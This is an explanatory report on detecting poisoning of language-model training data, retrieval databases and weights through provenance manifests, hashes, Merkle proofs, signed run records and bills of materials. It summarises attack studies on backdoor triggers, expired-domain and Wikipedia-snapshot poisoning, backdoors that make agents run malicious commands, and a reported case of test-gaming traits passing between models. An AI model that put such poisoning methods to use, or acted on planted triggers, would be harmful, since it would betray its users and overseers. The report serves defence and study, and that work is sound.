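# Detecting data and model poisoning through data provenance, fine-tuning records and monitoring of retrieval databases

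## What poisoning is and where it can be detected

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the text a language model learns from, the text it looks up while answering, or its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. A model with a backdoor can pass its ordinary tests because the people who write them don't know the trigger. Researchers score such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the poisoned system does what the attacker wanted.

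Nobody can read all the data that goes into a large model, so defenders rely on partial checks such as records, fingerprints, statistical searches and tests of the finished model. What each check can reveal depends on the stage at which defenders apply it, from the writing of a text to the reading of the model's answer.

### The path of one document

A cycling website's page on how to mend a puncture, with readers' comments underneath, can become training data for a language model. A crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages, saves the page. A second program strips out the menus and layout and keeps the plain text. Filters then discard pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written. The remaining pages are used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word).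 Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, often of questions paired with good answers. Someone might rewrite the puncture page as one of these pairs, so the same advice could also enter the training data at this stage.

Most comments planted on web pages would be lost before reaching a training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated these losses by swapping planted comments into saved copies of real pages, without posting anything on the live web. About 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned had comments, which probably overstates the opportunity for poisoning, since some of those pages may not let strangers post. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Together, these rates mean that poison would get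 through on about 0.13% of pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. Pages with their natural comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%. The filters therefore removed poisoned pages at roughly the same rate as ordinary ones, and a developer shouldn't count them as poison detectors.

The puncture page can also reach a reader without the model being trained on it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The operator splits documents into passages, computes an embedding for each one, and stores both in a retrieval database. An embedding is a list of numbers representing the text, and similar texts have embeddings that are close together. When a user asks about a flat tyre, the system computes an embedding of the question and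 fetches the passages with the nearest embeddings. A corrupted passage can do harm as soon as it enters the database. Deleting the passage stops the harm, whereas deleting a poisoned training document does not remove its effect from a model already trained on it.

| Point on the path | What an attacker could corrupt | What a check could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The article or the comments | Edit history; differences between two crawls |
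| Saved copy | The file, between download and use | Its fingerprint against an earlier one |
| Filtering | The rules, or the list of accepted sources | Removal counts; documents unlike their neighbours |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Examples, their order, code, settings | The log of the training run |
| Finished model | The file of weights | Fingerprint, signature, behaviour under test |
| Retrieval database | Passages or their embeddings | The log of additions and edits; odd passages |
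| Answer | Nothing new, but damage shows here | The passages or training examples behind it |

### Changed, from where, harmful?

The checks in the table answer three separate questions about an item: has it changed, where did it come from, and is it harmful?

A hash shows whether a file has changed. It is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. If today's hash matches last month's, the file is the same. A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain key vouched for a file. Neither involves any judgement about what the file means.

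Suppose a volunteer slips a wrong tyre pressure into the cycling site's repair guide, and the site then publishes the guide as a signed file. The hash matches and the signature is valid, even though the pressure is high enough to burst the tube. If an editor corrects the pressure, the file becomes safer but no longer matches the hash. An anonymous forum post may have had the right pressure all along.

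Deciding whether an item is harmful takes judgement, and detectors that attempt it make mistakes. Their false positive rate is the share of clean items they wrongly flag. In a corpus of many millions of items, even a low rate produces more flags than reviewers can check.

A deeper difficulty is that harm may come from a combination of items rather than from any single one. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists held no German words. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German on 72.0% of the test prompts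 that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

The proposed explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the first dataset, so nothing in the data ties German to the name in particular. The clean lists supply the contrast. The effect also appeared with a more harmful trait. Training on examples of a model gaming its tests, paired with a prompt that asked for this, produced misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate to 15.7%. These are small models (the main one has 8 billion parameters, or weights), and a 4-billion-parameter model did pick up German from poisoned lists alone once there were 100,000 of them. Even so, a reviewer who inspected the 5,000 lists, or even trained a test model on them, would have passed them as harmless, while a record of who supplied them would still have been useful.

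### Mistakes, and instructions from users

A wrong tyre pressure in a repair guide may be a typing error or deliberate poisoning, and the text alone can't show which. Telling them apart takes evidence of where the text came from, such as one account posting the same figure on forty sites, or an edit made from a login whose owner was on holiday. An operator will want to remove the passage in either case, but only poisoning calls for a search for other poisoned passages.

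A user who talks a model into ignoring its rules changes one conversation but not the data or weights, so this is not poisoning either. According to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, the taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, lists poisoning and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, as distinct attacks on generative systems. The distinction is less clear when somebody hides instructions in a web page and a RAG system stores that page. The text then works like a typed command, but it arrived through the database, where a log of additions would show it, so it makes sense to count it as poisoned retrieval data.

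A user can also set off a backdoor without meaning to. In one experiment in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the trigger was any file path that included a certain company's name, which an employee of that company might type during routine work.

### Four kinds of access

An attacker who publishes on the open web has the least control, because they don't know which pages a crawler will copy or which filters will run. Their text has to pass through the developer's collection process, so every check on collected data could detect it.

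Contributors to a shared dataset, such as Wikipedia editors or outside contractors who write fine-tuning examples, know where their text is going. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. The contractors work on much smaller datasets. If a developer records who contributed each item, they can remove everything from an account once one of its items looks bad.

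An insider with write access to the training files, the training code or the retrieval database can make an edit after the content checks have run. A hash taken before the edit will expose it, if the insider can't also rewrite the list of hashes.

Suppliers of ready-made models usually provide the weights without the training data, so the buyer has no training examples to search. A valid signature proves that the weights came from the supplier, but the supplier may have poisoned the model or unknowingly passed on poisoning from further up the supply chain. Without the data, the buyer can only test the model's behaviour and inspect its weights.

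### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model, often 0.1%. For a large model that is an enormous amount of text, so the threat seemed to shrink as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute.

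The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and repeated every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

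The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. With 500 it also worked at every size, and sooner. Anthropic's charts show the behaviour setting in roughly a quarter to half of the way through training with 500 documents, and around the halfway point or later with 250. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's, but this difference in proportion hardly affected the attack's success.

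Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. When the team trained GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch into German after a trigger, the attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The experiment leaves many questions open. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is about the simplest behavior to plant. The team also did not test realistic post-training, the fine-tuning and safety training that models go through before release. In a small simulation, 50 to 100 corrective examples sharply reduced the success of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, but those examples paired German questions with English answers. A defender who did not know what the backdoor does could not write such targeted examples.

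*SilentCall* (2026) supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but undermines 250 as a general figure. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, where the planted behaviour was a hidden use of software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000.

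Hu and colleagues added the missing post-training. They poisoned only the pretraining data, to make the models fetch and run an attacker's script, then used clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned (roughly 500,000 documents), the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing the file-path trigger and 10.5% of prompts containing a rare string of symbols. The backdoor can therefore survive post-training, but it barely did with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly's dose, where the rate was 1.4%. That dose was tested only with the rare string and in a single training run.

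Whether clean post-training removes a backdoor seems to depend on what the attacker planted and how. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, left Hu's file-path backdoor almost untouched. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the same kind of training deactivated a backdoor that had worked more than 90% of the time. Findings on model size also differ. Hu's larger models were more vulnerable, while Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one brand over another, found that larger models kept less of that preference after fine-tuning.

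A small, fixed number of poisoned documents is hard to find in a large corpus. If the clean documents in Souly's largest run were about as long as the poisoned ones, the corpus held some 155 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have had about a 1.6% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones. Adding clean data doesn't stop the attack and makes the search longer. A filter that caught 60% of the 250 would have left 100, a number at which the attack failed. If the attacker had planted 2,500, the filter would have needed to catch 96% to leave the same number. Defenders do have the advantage of moving second, as Anthropic points out, because the attacker has to commit to the documents before anyone inspects the data or the model.

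Monitoring a model's general quality won't detect poisoning that makes up a small share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the overall loss of quality grows approximately as a power of the poisoned share. To measure this loss, they used larger shares than backdoor studies do. A few hundred poisoned documents are a tiny share of a huge corpus. Even when 1% of a fine-tuning dataset was poisoned, the attacks in *PoisonForge* (2026) lowered scores on standard benchmarks by at most one percentage point across 12 models. After pretraining, Hu's poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

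## Recording where training data came from

Nobody is likely to find a few hundred poisoned documents among millions by reading them, but a developer can record where every document came from. When one bad document turns up, the developer can use that record to find others from the same source. This record is called the data's provenance, and it covers where the data came from, who has held it and how it has been changed.

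For the cycling site's puncture page, the origin is the web address and when the crawler copied it. Custody is the people and organisations that held the copy afterwards, in order: perhaps the crawler's operator, then a company that assembles datasets, then the developer. Transformation is whatever their programs did to the text, such as removing the menus or rewriting the advice as a question and answer. *Data Provenance*, from the US research institute RAND, quotes an IBM definition that mentions only origins and transformations. Custody belongs in the definition too, because everyone who held the file could have altered it.

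Integrity is a narrower property. Data has integrity if nobody has changed it since a stated moment, even if its provenance is unknown. A file from an anonymous forum, for example, may match its published hash exactly. Data can also have a known provenance but lack integrity, as when a log correctly traces a page to the cycling site but somebody edited the stored copy last week. Official usage blurs the two. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five partner agencies, quotes a definition in which integrity depends partly on provenance. It then gives a stricter sense, the only one a hash can test, in which data in transit is verifiably free of unexpected changes.

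### Building a manifest

A manifest is a list of the files in a dataset with their hashes and sources. To start one for the puncture page, the crawler saves the page and computes a hash of the exact bytes, usually with SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. It writes the hash next to the address and the time. The program that extracts the plain text then produces a new file, so the manifest gets a new line, which holds the new file's hash, the hash of the page behind it, and the program's name and version. Every later step adds a line in the same way. (The hashes below are invented and cut to four characters.)

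| File | Source | Produced by | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved page | Cycling site, 3 March, 14:02 | Crawler, version 2.1 | 7c1e |
| Plain text | 7c1e | Text extractor, version 5 | b04a |
| Question and answer | b04a | Contractor, account 12 | e95d |

Finally, the developer hashes the manifest and signs that hash. Anyone with the files can then recompute their hashes and compare them with the manifest. An altered file won't match its listed hash, a deleted file will be listed but missing, and an added file won't be listed. If an attacker rewrites the manifest to hide a change, the signature will no longer be valid unless they have the signing key.

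The middle lines help locate a fault. If the saved page has the right tyre pressure and the contractor's answer has the wrong one, the developer knows which account to look at. But the manifest starts with the crawler's visit, so if the pressure was already wrong on the website, the manifest preserves the error.

### Proving that one file belongs

A manifest for a billion records contains 32 gigabytes of hashes before anyone adds the sources, and a developer may not want to show all of it to outsiders. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised, condenses the whole list into a single hash. For eight files it looks like this:

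```
                      root
                /              \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The bottom row holds the hashes of the eight files. The developer joins h1 and h2 end to end and hashes the result to get h12. The same operation on h12 and h34 gives h1234, and on h1234 and h5678 it gives the root, which the developer signs and publishes.

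Suppose an auditor wants to check that file 3 was in the dataset. The developer provides file 3 and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes the file to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the published root, file 3 was in the dataset. The auditor never sees the other seven files. Changing one letter of file 3 would change h3 and every hash computed from it, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file or set of hashes that leads to the same root.

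Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof. For eight files, the proof contains three hashes, because 2³ = 8. For a billion records it contains 30, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, and at 32 bytes per hash they take up 960 bytes.

The proof can show that a document is in the list, but not that it is absent. A developer who wants to hide a document can decline to produce its proof, and the auditor cannot tell from the root that the document is there. To prove absence, the developer would have to disclose the full list or build the tree in sorted order, so that the auditor can see that the document is missing between two neighbouring entries. The root also does not show that the developer trained the model on these files.

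### Links that change after publication

Hashes matter most when the people who download a dataset might not see what its curators saw. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how easily this could happen with image datasets. Many of these, such as LAION-5B with its five billion entries, are lists of links and captions, because hosting the pictures would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. Users download the pictures from the original websites. If a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses.

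In 2023, buying enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of several hundred million images each, cost at most $60 a year. A budget of $1,000 was enough to control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of COYO-700M. Older datasets had a larger share of their images on expired domains. The share was 6.48% for PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, and 0.29% for LAION's main English list from 2022. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in that time.

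To find out whether anybody still downloaded these lists, the team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, answered every request with "not found", and counted the visitors who behaved like someone downloading the whole list. They logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified the chosen picture as intended 60% of the time.

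The team then checked whether anyone had already done this by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, one domain met both conditions, and it belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements. The team found no malicious case in LAION-400M either, but they could compare only embeddings for that dataset because nobody had kept the original files.

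Curators can prevent this attack by recording a hash of each picture when they first collect it. The downloader then hashes each file it receives and discards any that don't match. This works as long as the curator is honest and the picture was clean when it was collected.

However, a strict hash check would discard 62% of the Conceptual Captions 3M images that were still online in 2023. Of the dataset's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Almost all of the rest were presumably harmless pictures that a website had resized, cropped or saved in a new format. Perceptual hashes would keep more of them because they tolerate small visual changes, but Carlini and colleagues rejected these because an attacker can craft a picture to match. A strict check may well discard an even larger share of text, since one new comment or a changed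 date alters the hash of a whole page.

Practice has since partly improved. By the paper's 2024 version, six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, came with SHA-256 hashes of their images. The team had also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged, but users must switch it on. PubFig and FaceScrub, another face dataset, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

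### Edits timed before a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site, so developers use the complete copies it publishes. The program that makes these copies started on the 1st and 20th of each month in 2022. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the program reaches the page stays in that copy permanently.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with good timing could poison 6.5% of the English Wikipedia. They based this on 18 months of edit histories and made no edits themselves. For other languages, their estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They expected real attackers to poison less, because Wikipedia limits rapid editing and blocks offending addresses. However, the estimate also allows only one attempt per article, and repeated attempts could raise it.

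A hash can't reveal a malicious edit made before the snapshot, because the curator computes it from the already poisoned text and every downloaded copy matches. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied trusted moderators' corrections before release, the share of bad edits that editors had undone would rise from about 50% (the figure after five minutes) to 90%. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect roughly nine in ten articles, because editors catch vandalism in 2.5 hours on average and the attacker would no longer know when each article would be copied. Neither remedy requires discarding data, but both depend on somebody noticing the bad edit, and a subtle falsehood in a rarely read article could go unnoticed for longer than any reasonable delay.

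Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The NSA's May 2025 guidance still describes the snapshots as taken at known times.

### What the agencies ask for

The guidance covers both attacks and most of these remedies. Its other signatories are the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that curators attach a hash to every item on a list of links, revisit the links periodically, and remove or flag anything that has changed. They advise downloaders to discard any item that doesn't match its hash. They also recommend that Wikipedia and similar sites randomise their snapshots or freeze edits until reviewers have checked recent changes.

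The agencies ask for a provenance database within each organisation that is append-only, so people can add entries but can't alter old ones. Whoever revises a file signs the revision and stores it as a new entry alongside the original. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer aborts the run and audits the whole database. The agencies concede that an organisation may sometimes need to delete old material, which is hard to reconcile with an append-only database.

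They offer much less for pages crawled from the open web, where no curator has vetted an original and so no trusted version exists to hash. One suggestion is to trust an item only if it appears on many different websites. They add that organisations without the resources to check crawled data should avoid it until somebody builds an infrastructure for trust. Taken literally, this advice would deny a small developer the main source of pretraining text.

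Some of the agencies' advice looks weak against backdoors. They say suppliers should certify that their datasets and models contain no *known* compromised data, but a supplier can honestly sign this and still pass on poison that nobody has noticed. They also recommend adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but extra clean data did not stop the attack in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

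### Bills of materials

A company's internal database is of little use to a customer who receives only the finished model. Software buyers have long had the same problem, and in 2018 a US government agency formalised one solution, the software bill of materials, which lists a product's components and their origins. Two widely used formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have extensions for AI. SPDX can describe a dataset as a generic file with a name, a licence and a checksum. CycloneDX has a component type for data, which can include hashes and links to external documents.

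Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) argue in *TAIBOM* that neither format ties a dataset firmly enough to the weights trained on it. Their own format, the Trusted AI Bill of Materials, makes those ties explicit. It bundles datasets into a data pack, links the pack and the training code to a trained system, and links that system to its weights and to any product that uses them. Each object carries a signed hash and a link to the objects it came from.

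The links are useful in a recall. If the cycling dataset turns out to be poisoned, an operator can follow them from the dataset to every data pack that included it, every model trained on those packs, and every product that runs one of the models. With only a list of ingredients for each product, the operator would have to reconstruct some of those steps.

The new format's own designers made this comparison, which covers features but includes no measurements. They also list detecting poisoned data among the format's uses, but that claim is too broad. The method they describe compares hashes, so it would catch changes made to the dataset after signing but miss anything an attacker had planted before. Safronov and colleagues do warn that "trusted" in their sense doesn't mean secure.

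### Atlas

Any of these formats can contain a false entry if the person filling it in is careless or lying. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a prototype framework from Intel Labs, addresses this by having the machine produce the record while the work runs.

A small program called an attestation client runs alongside each data processing or training job and hashes every file the job reads or writes. The job runs inside a trusted execution environment, a region that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and that can provide cryptographic evidence of what code is running in it. When a step ends, the client writes a record of the inputs, outputs, settings and code, and signs it with a key from the isolated region. The record also includes the hash of every input's own record, so the records form a chain from the deployed model back to the earliest data the system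 handled.

The client sends its records to a transparency log, an append-only Merkle tree run by the model's vendor or an independent party. The log also stores known-good hashes. A verification service first checks the signatures and compares the files with those hashes, then examines the evidence that the expected code ran, and finally follows the chain back as far as the customer's policy requires.

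The prototype added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests. Checking time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel processing cut it by up to half. The tests covered the fine-tuning of BERT, a small language model from 2018, and of a program that ranks search results, so they are weak evidence of how much time the prototype would add to pretraining. The prototype did not yet fully support graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models.

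Spoczynski and colleagues based their case for Atlas's security on its design and did not report testing it with planted poison. The design assumes that the hardware and the log can be trusted. Under those assumptions, Atlas should expose a cloud provider that swaps files partway through a job. If the job reads poisoned web pages from the start, Atlas will accurately record that it read them, but the record will not show that they were poisoned.

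### Research agents and a poisoned dataset

*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, July 2026) measured how often a provenance check catches poisoned data. The study tested AI research agents that came across the poison while searching for data, and did not train any model on it.

The team tested three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each agent received a research question on one of five topics, such as hiring discrimination or the safety of self-driving cars, and had to find its own data. For each topic, the researchers had altered a real dataset to support a false conclusion, with one version that contradicted the real finding and another that exaggerated it. They added misleading descriptions and stored the altered copies in private repositories that looked public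 to the agents.

In the first 450 runs, the agents had no special defence. They downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84.22% of runs and repeated its false results in their reports without a caveat in 49.56%. They flagged a problem in 6.0%, usually attributing it to honest error. One agent claimed the fake study was pre-registered, meaning that its authors had published their plan beforehand. In some runs, agents criticised the genuine dataset, as the fake dataset's description encouraged them to.

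A second set of 450 runs compared three conditions. The first used a short research prompt with no defence. The second added instructions to behave as a rigorous and sceptical scientist. The third kept those instructions and added a provenance audit, in which the agent looked for papers citing the dataset, weighed its downloads and other social markers, checked for odd statistics, compared it with related datasets, and considered whether someone had manipulated it.

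| Share of runs in which the agent | No defence | Scientist instructions | Instructions and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the poisoned dataset | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Let false results into its report, with or without caveats | 77.33% | 55.33% | 8.67% |
| Flagged a problem, as manipulation or as error | 8.0% | 30.67% | 77.33% |

Full detection, in which the agent recognised deliberate manipulation, reached 58.67% with the audit (95% confidence interval about 51% to 66%), compared with 14.0% with the scientist instructions alone. No audited run ended with the agent presenting a false result without a caveat. The three agents also tended to miss different cases, so counting a dataset as suspect when any of them flagged it raised detection under the audit by another 18.67 percentage points.

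Provenance's contribution to this success is less clear. The agents relied most on comparison with related datasets, then on odd statistics, and both are checks on content. They relied much less on citing papers and social markers, which are closer to a record of origin. The analysis relates each agent's final verdict to its own scores on the five checks, so it can't show which check would have worked alone. The comparison may also have been easier than usual because every poisoned dataset had a genuine original online, which a fabricated dataset on an obscure question would not have.

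In three cases the audit advised against a genuine dataset, which Gyevnár and colleagues report as a false positive rate of 2.0%. Poisoned datasets are probably rare, so even at this rate false alarms could far outnumber detections. If one dataset in 1,000 were poisoned, and the detection and false positive rates both held, an agent auditing 100,000 datasets would flag 77 of the 100 poisoned ones and about 2,000 clean ones. All the datasets in the study were tables on contested social questions, so the rates may not apply to the text that language models train on.

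### A true record of a poisoned page

If the owner of the cycling site plants the dangerous tyre pressure himself, the page is poisoned even though every line of the manifest is true.

The record can't be used to find the first bad page, but it shortens the rest of the investigation. If the hashes match at every step from the crawl to the training set, they rule out later tampering by an insider, so the developer can focus on the website. The developer can then pull everything else that came from the same owner. How well that works depends on how precisely the manifest describes the data's origin. A domain name alone isn't enough, because the domain may have changed hands since the curator last looked, as in the attack on lists of links. A domain name also doesn't identify who wrote a comment. Graf and colleagues inserted their poison into saved pages as comments. If the manifest listed only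 the cycling site as the origin of such a comment, the developer would blame the wrong person and miss the same commenter's work elsewhere.

Requiring agreement between many websites, as the agencies suggest, would catch a false tyre pressure that appears on only one site, but it would also discard a correct repair tip that only one mechanic had written down. It would not catch poison that makes no factual claim, such as a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, unless the developer discarded all text that appears only once.

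### The claim about DeepSeek

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) state as fact in *AI Integrity* that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025. By their account, he put malicious text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained on it, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. If this is true, the attack would be an important example of poisoning through genuine public sources.

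The evidence for this claim is weak. Banerjee and Aarne cite only a post co-written by Pliny the Liberator, the person who claims the success. They cite no confirmation from DeepSeek and no independent experiment.

The claim about this episode is plausible but unverified. Verifying it would require evidence that the repository files were in DeepSeek's training data and that they caused the behaviour. DeepSeek published the model's weights without the training data, but a Merkle root from the time of training would allow the company to prove inclusion with a few dozen hashes. Causation is a separate question, because a model that responds to a certain prompt by breaking its rules may be easy to jailbreak in general, or may have retrieved the text through a search tool while answering. The cleanest test would compare the model with one trained on the same data minus the suspect files, which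 would be very expensive for a model of this size.

### Text written by another model

Synthetic data is text generated by a model that was itself trained on data. If a model rewrites the puncture page as a question and answer, the new text comes from both the website and the model, so a manifest that names only the website is incomplete.

Provenance records should include the model that generated a dataset, because the data can pass on habits that its contents don't reveal. Clarke and colleagues' number lists contained no German words but helped to pass on a habit of answering in German. An entry naming the model that generated the lists and its instructions would have given a reason to be careful.

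A useful entry for synthetic text would therefore include the generator's name, the hash of its weights, the full prompt with any hidden instructions, the settings and the date. In a system like Atlas, it could also link to the generator's own chain of records. The NSA and its partners similarly want developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on, to give assurances about their training data. They also tell customers to track which data went into each line of models.

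Developers often can't trace model-generated training text very far back. A developer who generates it with a model rented over the internet can't hash the model's weights, and the supplier may replace the model without changing its name. Even when the developer has the weights, the model's training data may be unpublished. The manifest should then mark the generator's own sources as unknown, so that if the generator later proves to have a backdoor, the developer can at least find every text it generated.

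## Keeping records of fine-tuning runs

A manifest lists the text that went into a model, but the same text can produce different models if the developer changes the starting weights, the training code or the settings. A run record logs all of these for one training run. Run records are more useful for fine-tuning than for pretraining, because developers can usually afford to repeat a fine-tuning run to test a suspicion of poisoning.

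### Why fine-tuning is exposed

One contractor could supply a few hundred poisoned examples to a fine-tuning dataset in a single file, which may be more than enough to compromise the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which 100 poisoned examples let an attacker steer a model's answers on other tasks with a trigger phrase.

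Many developers also start from a model they downloaded from a public site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a modified version.

Other models also generate some of the training examples. To train an agent (a model that acts by calling tools or clicking through web pages), developers often record a larger "teacher" model doing tasks, then fine-tune a smaller model on the recordings. Anything the teacher encounters on a web page can end up in those recordings.

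Small datasets do have an advantage for defenders, who can read a thousand examples and retrain the model without a suspect file.

### What to write down

In the table below, a batch is a small group of examples that the model learns from in one step, and the random seed is the number that determines how the training program shuffles the examples.

| Entry in the run record | What an investigator can rule out if it matches the approved value |
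|---|---|
| Hash of the starting model | A swap or edit of the starting weights after approval |
| Dataset manifest | Files that somebody added, removed or changed |
| Version of the code and its libraries | A tampered script or software package |
| Settings | A change in how long or how strongly the model trained on the data |
| Random seed and order of batches | A different shuffle of the same examples |
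| Hashes of the checkpoints | A swap of the weights during or after the run |
| Evaluation results, when repeated | A change in the tested behaviour since release |
| Name of the approver | A run that nobody authorised |

Several of these entries appear in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project. The Coalition also wants developers to protect the mixture weights, which set the share of training data drawn from each source, with a cryptographic record. If somebody raised the share of text from forums from 5% to 40%, every file would still match the manifest, but the model would train on any poisoned forum posts eight times as often.

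The Coalition recommends signing each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and verifying it before the next stage of training. Checkpoints can also show roughly when a behaviour appeared. If the model from step 300 behaves well and the model from step 400 doesn't, the batches in between are a sensible place to start looking, although earlier ones may have contributed.

### Two runs and one extra file

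Suppose a chain of bicycle shops fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions. The version from 2 June gives the right tyre pressures, but the version from 9 June gives a dangerous pressure whenever a customer mentions one particular tyre. The chain compares the fine-tuning records for the two versions. (The details are invented, and the hashes are cut to four characters.)

| Entry | 2 June | 9 June |
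|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41fa | 41fa |
| Training code | 9d02 | 9d02 |
| Settings | Three passes over the data | Three passes over the data |
| Random seed | 17 | 17 |
| Dataset | 11 files | The same 11 files, plus 300 answers from account 12 |
| Order of batches | a6e0 | c37b |
| Final weights | 5b18 | e902 |

The matching entries rule out a different starting model, altered code and changed settings. The final weights were bound to differ. The batch order also differs despite the identical seed, because 300 extra examples change the whole shuffle. The new file and the new batch order remain as possible causes.

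To separate them, the shop trains a third model, replacing the suspect file with 300 answers of the same kind that its own mechanics have checked. If the bad advice disappears and does not return when the training is repeated with two or three other seeds, the file is the likely cause. The shop can then read the suspect file's answers and look up everything else from account 12. It should compare the models' behaviour rather than their hashes, because rounding differences between computers can give two repeats of the same run different weights even without tampering.

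Deleting the file would have been a worse test than replacing it. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the German answers appeared only after the researchers added clean number lists to the tainted ones. An investigator comparing those two runs would have suspected the clean lists, and deleting them would have made the German answers disappear. Replacing them with other clean lists would probably have left the answers in place, which would have pointed the investigator back to the older, tainted lists.

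### Signing the model and the build

The shop's customers, or another company that buys the model, need a way to check that they have received the right files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a tool for this called model signing. It produces a signed manifest of the files in the model's folder, which a buyer can check the same way as a dataset's manifest. The model's publisher normally signs the manifest.

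Signing only helps if publishers do it. In the Google white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) noted that Hugging Face already let uploaders sign models with personal cryptographic keys, but few did, probably because managing the keys was a chore. OpenSSF's tool can also use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an account login, so the publisher doesn't have to guard a long-term key.

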